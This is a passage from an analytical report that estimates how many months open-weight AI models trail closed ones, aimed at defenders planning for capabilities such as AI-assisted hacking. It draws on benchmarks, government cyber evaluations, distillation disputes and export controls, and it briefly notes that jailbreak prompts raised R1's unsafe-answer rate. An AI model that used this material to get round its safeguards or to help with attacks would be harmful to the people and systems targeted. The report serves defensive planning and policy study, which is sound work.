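| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before extra training | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1's 32-billion-parameter copy | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | not published | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

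The cheap models came close to o1-preview in mathematics or passed it, but none came within ten points of it in science. Going from 1,000 examples to 800,000 added 16 points on AIME but less than three on GPQA Diamond. A model can apparently learn to reason step by step from a few examples, but much of its scientific knowledge has to come from the pre-training that others had already paid for.

Even in mathematics, the claim that Sky-T1 matched o1-preview depends on whose scores one uses. NovaSky reported 40 per cent for o1-preview on AIME, which put Sky-T1 ahead by one question out of 30, but in the table Sky-T1 is slightly behind.

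The s1 model also reproduced less of the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 than its scores suggest. o1 gives better answers when it has more time to reason. To imitate this, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever s1 was about to stop, which led it to re-examine its answer. This helped a little, but the gains levelled off after about six additions, and more could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that nearly all of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such models came from comparing them with versions whose reasoning researchers had cut short. Cutting a model's reasoning short makes its answers worse, but that doesn't mean extra time would make them better than normal.

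### How long it took to match o1

The shortest common estimate is about 4.3 months, the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. It assumes that an open-weight developer has caught up once one of its models passes o1-preview's score on a chosen test, so the date depends heavily on the test. QwQ beat o1-preview on AIME before R1 was released, while R1 scored slightly below o1-preview on GPQA Diamond.

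In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard. They averaged results from several reasoning tests, scaling each test so that the best score of the period was 100. On this scale R1 was still 12.1 points behind when it came out. DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025, about 8.5 months after o1-preview.

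On WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, open-weight models took longer still. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that after 11 months, neither version of R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with o1. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they rest on very few models.

| Standard for catching up | Model that met it | Time since o1-preview |
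|---|---|---|
| Passing o1-preview on AIME | QwQ | under 4 months |
| Releasing a model comparable to o1 in mathematics | R1 | 4.3 months |
| Closing the gap on an average of reasoning tests | R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Matching o1 on WeirdML | none by then | over 11 months |

A defender should plan around the test that most resembles the attack they fear. An attacker who needs help with only one task can use the first model that does it well enough, even if that model is worse than o1 at everything else. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues surely go too far in claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but DeepSeek itself reported that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. A model needs to operate other software to plan and carry out a cyberattack, so R1's contest scores would have overstated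 its value to a hacker.

### If the capability had been dangerous

OpenAI's secrecy about o1 would have given defenders between four months and a year. After that, DeepSeek's safeguards would have offered little protection. When DeepSeek tested R1 without outside filters, prompts designed to get around its refusals raised the share of unsafe answers from 25 to 86 per cent. The share was 4 per cent with the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service, but those filters don't come with the weights.

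DeepSeek had skilled engineers, a base model that took millions of dollars to train and perhaps a billion dollars' worth of chips, so its achievement doesn't show that a small group could have done the same from scratch. Sky-T1 and s1 cost so little because other companies had already trained both the models they were built from and the models they learned from. So in early 2025, only a few well-funded companies could have ended the buffer.

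The method also suits some dangerous skills better than others. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer quickly, as it can with a mathematics problem. A program can often check software attacks too, by testing whether they succeed on a practice system. It can't check instructions for making a virus this way, because a real test takes weeks of laboratory work. A follower could therefore probably use R1's method to catch up much more easily in hacking than in biology. R1's weaker results on science and factual questions also suggest that catching up in biology would take longer.

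## How far open models have lagged in practice

Open-weight developers took from under four months to more than eleven months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, depending on the test. Several groups have since measured the lag between closed and open-weight models across many releases, and their estimates range from two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from which tests the groups used and how they decided that one model had caught up with another.

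### Starting and stopping the clock

Researchers pick a test and a score, start a clock on the day a closed model first reaches that score, and stop it on the day an open-weight model does. If *c(s)* is the date on which the first closed model reached score *s*, and *o(s)* is the date on which the first open-weight model did, the lag at that score is

*L(s) = o(s) − c(s)*

A new open-weight model usually reaches several scores that no open-weight model had reached before, and the lag behind the first model to reach each score can vary widely. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, reached one score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 about ten months after another model first did, although Kimi K2.5 as a whole was less far behind. Measuring the lag only at the highest score a new model reaches therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over all the scores that are new to open-weight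 models.

Researchers can currently measure only the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the best closed models were only as good as the best open-weight model is now. Defenders need to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight developers will take to match a closed model released this week. That lag can't be measured yet because it depends on models nobody has finished training.

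The backward-looking and forward-looking figures are equal as long as the lag stays the same. If the lag is shrinking, the backward-looking figure overstates how much time defenders have. Suppose open-weight developers have been taking eight months to catch up, but need only three to match a closed model released in June. A defender who relied on the older figure would prepare for February but face the capability in September. If the lag is growing, the same mistake makes the defender finish early, which does much less harm.

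Averaging over recent closed models doesn't solve the problem, because open-weight models haven't caught up with all of them yet. Suppose three closed models came out 11 months ago. Open-weight models matched one after three months and another after five, but still haven't matched the third. The two known lags average four months. The third lag is already 11 months, so the average for all three is at least 6.3 months and could be much longer. Leaving out unmatched models makes the lag look too short, and those models usually have the most advanced capabilities, which worry defenders most. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep those patients in the data and record that they survived at least that long. A good forward-looking estimate of the lag would treat unmatched models the same way.

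### General ability

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. In October 2025 it took the scores that both closed and open-weight models had reached and measured how much later the open-weight models reached them. From January 2023 to October 2025 the lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The interval is for the average, and individual lags fell well outside it. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, while for part of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

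In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag using a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months. This is only weak evidence that the lag had grown from the earlier estimate of 3.5 months, because the methods differ and the earlier estimate's interval includes four months.

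The result also depends on what "significantly better" means. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its test scores and recalculated the index for each. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so a model that was probably still slightly worse could qualify. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

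Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of rule matters. Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at its release. But the uncertainty on each score is several points wide, so the looser rule could treat it as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model, which would shorten the lag. The looser rule is the more cautious one for a defender, because an attacker may well succeed with a slightly worse model.

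A third way to describe the same data makes the gap look larger. On an average day, the best closed model was 8 points ahead. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In 2026, the team that runs WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, measured how long open models lagged on 17 benchmarks. On most of them, it measured a separate lag at every five-point step in the score. Few benchmarks include every important model, so the team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed a result. The team dropped the cases where Claude judged that it would, but overruled some of these judgements to include more cases. That left about 110 lags.

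Open-weight models were most recently four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can find, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so finding the same trend in both is some evidence that it is real.

The data are uneven, though. About 70 per cent of the scores on GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics, came from the models' developers. Some of the private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies that test a closed model on ARC-AGI have to send the questions to the model's developer. Access to the questions would help closed models, so the true lag on private tests may be shorter than eight to ten months.

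The shortest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), who used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

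By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag drops whenever someone releases a strong open-weight model, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Raschka's figures at release therefore show the lag at its lowest, while Epoch AI's daily average also includes the long waits between releases. Raschka also uses only each model's highest score, which shortens the lag further.

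### Hacking

General indexes are a poor guide to any particular danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking skill directly and reported its July 2026 results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two contenders for the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

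In one set of tests, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suited someone technical with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

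AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

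AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the network attacks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI warns against assuming that open-weight developers will catch up as quickly with recent jumps in hacking skill, such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

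The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so these are estimates of what a customer would pay, not what AISI spent.

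AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker cares about money. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4-Pro. If a model succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, 45 attempts will almost certainly include a success, though extra attempts won't help with a step the model can't do at all. At equal cost, the lag may therefore be shorter than AISI's figures suggest, at least for tasks where a failed attempt doesn't alert the victim.

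The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. With help from ten professional hackers, researchers estimated how long each task takes a person, and they put an earlier version, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index built for hacking and found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

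| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| WeirdML team | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| WeirdML team | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months for the best open-weight model |
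| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the difference in lag between public and private tests probably comes from training on leaked questions or similar ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more heavily than closed developers do, so its four-month figure may be too low. The WeirdML team speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because the big closed developers see how paying customers use their models and can train for that.

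Unusual tests give some support to the idea. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test that has questions on 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Few developers would think to train their models for it, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Leaked questions can't fully explain the short lags, however. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which should make them hard to train on, yet the best open-weight model was only four months behind on its short hacking tasks. The lag also seems to depend on task length. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the lag at four months on Artificial Analysis's general index but at up to eight months on METR's tests, which measure how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggested that developers who are behind may tune their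 models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or that open-weight models may be worse at long tasks. Its later hacking results favour the second explanation, because GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks even though AISI designed both.

Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show a similar difference within one model. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78. In a six-hour test of the same skill, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. A researcher would conclude from CyberGym alone that there was no lag left, but might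 conclude from the six-hour test alone that the lag was large.

Developers also choose which skills to work on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are training their open-weight models specifically to improve at hacking, while some American companies are delaying models over security concerns. Both would make the lag shorter for hacking than for a skill with less commercial value.

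Testers can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it didn't look for the best instructions and tools for each one. An attacker could go further and retrain a downloaded model for a particular kind of attack. Several organisations that run private tests keep their questions secret by using independent hosting companies instead of sending the questions to a Chinese developer. Faults at those companies can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Closed models also benefit from chance, because the first model to pass a given score has often been slightly lucky, and researchers tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early.

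The measured lag can also understate the buffer, because it can miss models that developers keep to themselves. Raschka counts only closed models that are publicly available, and Epoch AI can't rate a model that has too few public scores. If a company announces a dangerous capability but withholds the model, defenders can still start preparing that day. The end date can be misleading too if it is based on an announcement, because an attacker who wants to run a model privately has to wait for its weights. Axios reported in August 2026 that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, though by October Epoch AI counted it as the leading open-weight model.

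Finally, Artificial Analysis replaces some of the tests in its index from time to time. The new version compares current models better, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index that Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time. Cloutier and colleagues argue that measuring every model on a single set of tests is also a mistake, because each test suits the period in which it was written. On an easy old test, a model from last year and one from this year may both score 98 per cent, which hides a lag of many months. Epoch AI's index partly addresses this problem by putting old and new tests on one scale.

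### Is the gap widening?

In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at about four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also in Tom's Hardware, gave Mozilla's range as three to six months and warned that tighter limits on chips and distillation could increase the lag to nine months.

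The nine-month figure is a forecast of what may happen if Chinese developers can no longer learn as much from American models. The article's main measurement is the gap in points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Tom's Hardware mentions that Artificial Analysis had just changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Some of the apparent widening since the summer therefore came from the new tests.

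Raschka's count includes the same two models. Fable 5.2 was ahead there too, by 368 points to 337, but the closed models had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score only three months earlier. Kimi's 64-day lag at release was also the shortest Raschka gives for any model. A model can be many points behind but only a short time behind if the leaders have just made a big jump.

The longer record is mixed. The WeirdML team found that the lag had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests. AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Barry's later figure of 6–7 months is at the top of that last range, but it comes from different tests and a different model, so it doesn't show that the lag in hacking grew between July and October.

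It was also too early for the backward-looking lag to show much, because developers had probably trained most of the open-weight models available in November before the new limits took full effect. If the limits work, the first sign will be a long wait for the next strong open-weight model, with the lag growing each day. Raschka's count will reach six months if nobody improves on Kimi K3.1 Pro before March 2027, but one strong release before then would bring it down again, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in November. The reports are a good reason to measure the lag again in early 2027, but they don't yet justify planning for a nine-month lag.

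### From a download to a home computer

The best open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, these parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes, while the best gaming graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory. Anyone running a model at home therefore needs a much smaller one, and small models reach any given capability later.

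Epoch AI's latest study of the question, from August 2025, estimated that a gaming card could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. Scores from Epoch's May 2026 data allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which at half a byte each take up about 18 gigabytes and would fit on such a card. It scored 144.9 on the general index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, released in April 2025). So it was ten to twelve months behind the best closed models, at the slow end of the earlier estimate.

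Open-weight models of any size lagged by six months under Epoch AI's strict rule, and reaching a home computer took roughly four to six months more. That second figure rests on one model, whose score comes from the version Alibaba runs on its own servers. Compressing the model to fit a gaming card would probably make it somewhat worse.

This extra time matters only for people who have little money and insist on keeping everything on their own machines. Anyone else can rent a server or use a hosted copy of the full-sized model. A long attempt at breaking into a network costs $1.19, which even a teenager could afford.

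### Which figure to plan on

A defender worried about hacking should assume that an open-weight model will be able to do the same short tasks as a closed model, such as finding a flaw in a particular program, about four months after the closed model's public release. For long attacks that a model carries out alone, six to seven months is a better estimate. AISI provides the best evidence for both estimates, because its tasks resemble real attacks and would be hard for developers to train for. Epoch AI also found a four-month lag in general ability, though its figure could be too low for the reasons above.

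The short end of the range is the safer choice for urgent work. Four months is roughly an average, so some capabilities will spread faster, and Raschka's two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an early example. A hospital also loses very little by repairing its systems three months too soon, compared with being open to attack for three months if it repairs them late.

The lag of eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks is probably a better guide to when an open-weight model will match a closed one across a wide range of work. A company choosing which model to buy might use that figure, but it is less relevant to an attacker, who needs only one skill.

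There is no good estimate of the lag for biological weapons capabilities. AISI says that its hacking results can't be applied to other capabilities, and the general indexes mostly test mathematics, programming and reasoning. Open-weight models' weaker results on unfamiliar tests suggest a longer lag in biology, but relying on that would be reckless. Until somebody measures the lag, planners should use the same four months, though this may be too pessimistic.

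Better data would settle much of this. A testing institute could keep a set of dangerous tasks secret and give them to every leading model, closed or open, within days of its release. It would need to put equal effort into getting good performance from each model, and retrain the open-weight models for the task as a serious attacker would. It should include long tasks with active defenders, compare models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of tokens, and test the best model that fits on a gaming card. It should also report lags that have not yet ended, such as "at least seven months so far". AISI already has suitable hacking tasks and said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on them once the weights were out. The largest gap in the data is in biology, where governments may not want to publish the tasks or even the scores, but could still publish the lag in months.

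## What can make the buffer longer

Toner would lengthen a buffer by forecasting the capability better, so that the buffer starts earlier, and by slowing the capability's spread, so that it ends later. Companies and governments can slow the spread by keeping model weights closed, restricting who uses a model, protecting the weights from theft, blocking distillation, or limiting access to chips.

### Starting earlier

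When companies test their models for dangerous skills, including through uplift trials in biology, the buffer starts for everyone else only if outsiders learn the results. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that companies decide for themselves whether and when to share these results. She suggested that they report tests of hacking, biological and nuclear skills directly to the government. An independent auditor could review commercially sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. She also wants companies to disclose how much they use their own AI models, including unreleased ones, to speed up research, which would help outsiders forecast capabilities that nobody has demonstrated yet.

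Test results reveal almost nothing about how to build a model, but rivals can learn from them that a capability is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Announcing a capability may therefore make the buffer end sooner as well as start sooner. The benefits to defenders usually outweigh this drawback, since rivals will learn of the capability anyway once the product goes on sale.

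### Closed weights and the one developer who publishes

Toner considers the current pattern valuable: the leading companies keep their best models private, and comparable open-weight models follow months or years later. But the buffer depends on the fastest developer willing to publish its weights. If such developers reach a capability after *t₁*, *t₂*, … *tₙ* months, the buffer lasts

*B = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)*

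Suppose five developers would publish their models 6, 7, 9, 12 and 14 months after the first demonstration. Persuading the fastest to keep its model closed would lengthen the buffer by one month, and persuading the fastest three would lengthen it by six. If the fastest refused, the buffer would last six months even if the other four agreed.

Developers also change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open AI in July 2024, but Epoch AI recounts that by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba had also shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1.

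A shortage of chips can encourage developers to publish their models' weights. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, Chinese companies in 2025 often had enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve its users. If they published the weights, foreign hosting companies with Nvidia chips could run the model for them. Export controls may therefore delay a Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish the weights.

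### Managed access and stolen weights

After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, OpenAI did the same with a similar hacking model under a programme called Daybreak. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects this to become normal. American security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, then vetted companies, then the public.

Managed access keeps a model away from attackers and from rivals who would train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI thinks companies with little computing power would struggle to keep up through distillation if the leaders sold their best models only to selected customers.

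It's hard to tell how much time managed access has gained, because nobody knows how soon other developers would have caught up if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. They caught up within months on the easier skill of finding flaws. By October 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had matched a later Mythos model on a test of finding known software flaws, though it was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. Managed access also stops working when another developer offers a similar model without vetting its customers.

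Thieves can end a buffer without waiting for anyone to publish. The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, Toner told the senators, so stealing them is difficult but possible. She described three thefts from the industry:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of how it develops its technology.
- Linwei Ding copied confidential files, many of them about AI chips, while working at Google. A court convicted him in January 2026.
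- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

These cases show that AI companies are vulnerable, but none of the thieves is known to have taken a leading model's weights, so the cases aren't evidence that better security has already lengthened a buffer. Security also can't stop followers from making the same discoveries or hiring people who know them, and Toner notes that a valuable research secret may be only a sentence long.

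### The accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and answers that avoid censored topics |
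| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request could look harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans.

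Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations from their own records, which makes the general claim more credible, but all three compete with the companies they accuse. Distillation is a normal technique, which Google uses to make its cheaper Flash models from larger Gemini models. The American companies allege that distilling their models breached their terms of service.

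None of the three accused developers appears to have answered the February claims in detail. In July, Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the model's architecture, which leaves open whether it had used Claude's outputs in earlier work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot who said the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

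The alleged copying seems to have grown after February. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a campaign larger than the first three combined. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Either Anthropic's first defences failed to discourage these developers, or it had become better at detecting their exchanges.

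### How many months distillation saves

The highest estimate of distillation's effect comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute found that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips would. Based on computing power alone, Chinese models would be about 13 months behind, but the measured gap is about six and a half months.

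This estimate attributes the whole six-and-a-half-month difference to distillation and none of it to good engineering or published research. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made real innovations. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Six months is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the time American companies could gain by stopping distillation completely.

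Epoch AI's estimate is similar but less certain. It thinks distillation lets a developer get close to a leading model's general ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. If a follower needs *m* times less computation, and the required computation already falls by a factor of *g* a year, distillation saves it

*ln(m) / ln(g)*

years. At Epoch AI's sixfold yearly rate, halving the computation saves about five months, and cutting it to a quarter saves about nine.

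The saving can be much larger for a single skill. Epoch AI estimates that when DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs, the models reached their mathematics scores with at least hundreds of times less pre-training computation, but their science scores with only several times less. A company copying only hacking skills might therefore catch up faster than the estimates for general ability suggest. Anthropic claims that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, did this for GLM-5.3.

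The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion for distilling R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of similar length, it collected just over 1 billion tokens. That is a small amount for a general model, but the s1 model learned to reason much better from 1,000 examples.

### Blocking the copying

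In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic limits the movement of reasoning records between accounts, blocks attempts to extract them with an automatic filter, and bans or charges repeat offenders. Anthropic concentrates on the reasoning because another model learns more from a record of how Claude solved a problem than from the answer.

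The figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A 90 per cent fall in stolen reasoning may reduce what followers learn by less than that, because they can still train on final answers, choose their questions more carefully, or turn to another company's model. During the campaign that Anthropic detected in February, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

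Several companies therefore have to block distillation at the same time. They already share some information about it, but Toner told the senators that the companies' lawyers advise caution because cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. Even full cooperation wouldn't prevent distillation from open-weight models, since anyone can run a downloaded copy and collect as many outputs as they like.

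Detecting distillation could also give defenders early warning. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax was trying to copy. If American companies shared such information quickly, defenders might learn roughly when a capability would become widely available.

### Chips and rented computing

Export controls suit a frontier target better than a fixed-capability target, because the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling.

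The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 illustrates the difference. The United States already restricted chip exports to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips from data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

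The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count as one. Those 300 servers would have exceeded the limit if each held the usual eight chips.

But a company could repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, on 750 similar chips in about five months without reaching the limit. If a new dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train and the computation required falls sixfold each year, 750 chips could do it in the same time after a little under three years. The rule can therefore delay the first Chinese model with a capability, but it won't permanently keep that capability from smaller developers, much less from someone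 who only wants to run a published model.

*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, presents Z.ai's success as proof that export controls don't work. Z.ai released a strong model, GLM-4.5, about six months after the US government blacklisted the company, and the model ran on only eight Nvidia chips. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this is better evidence that controls can't contain a finished model than that they fail to slow the development of new ones.

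There is some evidence that export controls on chips make the buffer longer. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Chinese companies could still rent the chips that stayed in Malaysia, so the fall in imports doesn't show how much computing power they lost.

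A company might get around the new rule by splitting its work among data centres that appear unconnected, or by hiding behind an intermediary. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies, and that a supplier must assume the worst if a data centre won't identify its customers. The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service.

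### The reported delays of autumn 2026

Most of the evidence that the tighter limits are slowing Chinese releases comes from the Reuters report, which relies on unnamed sources. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation and said the computing rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A source familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, usually six months apart, could be a year or more apart if it lost all its overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

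The new rule took effect on 19 November, after the delay had already happened, so it can't explain much of it. Some data centres also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission for existing arrangements. The reported effects are therefore mostly forecasts. Large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. Also in November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims performs as well as models about three to four times its size.

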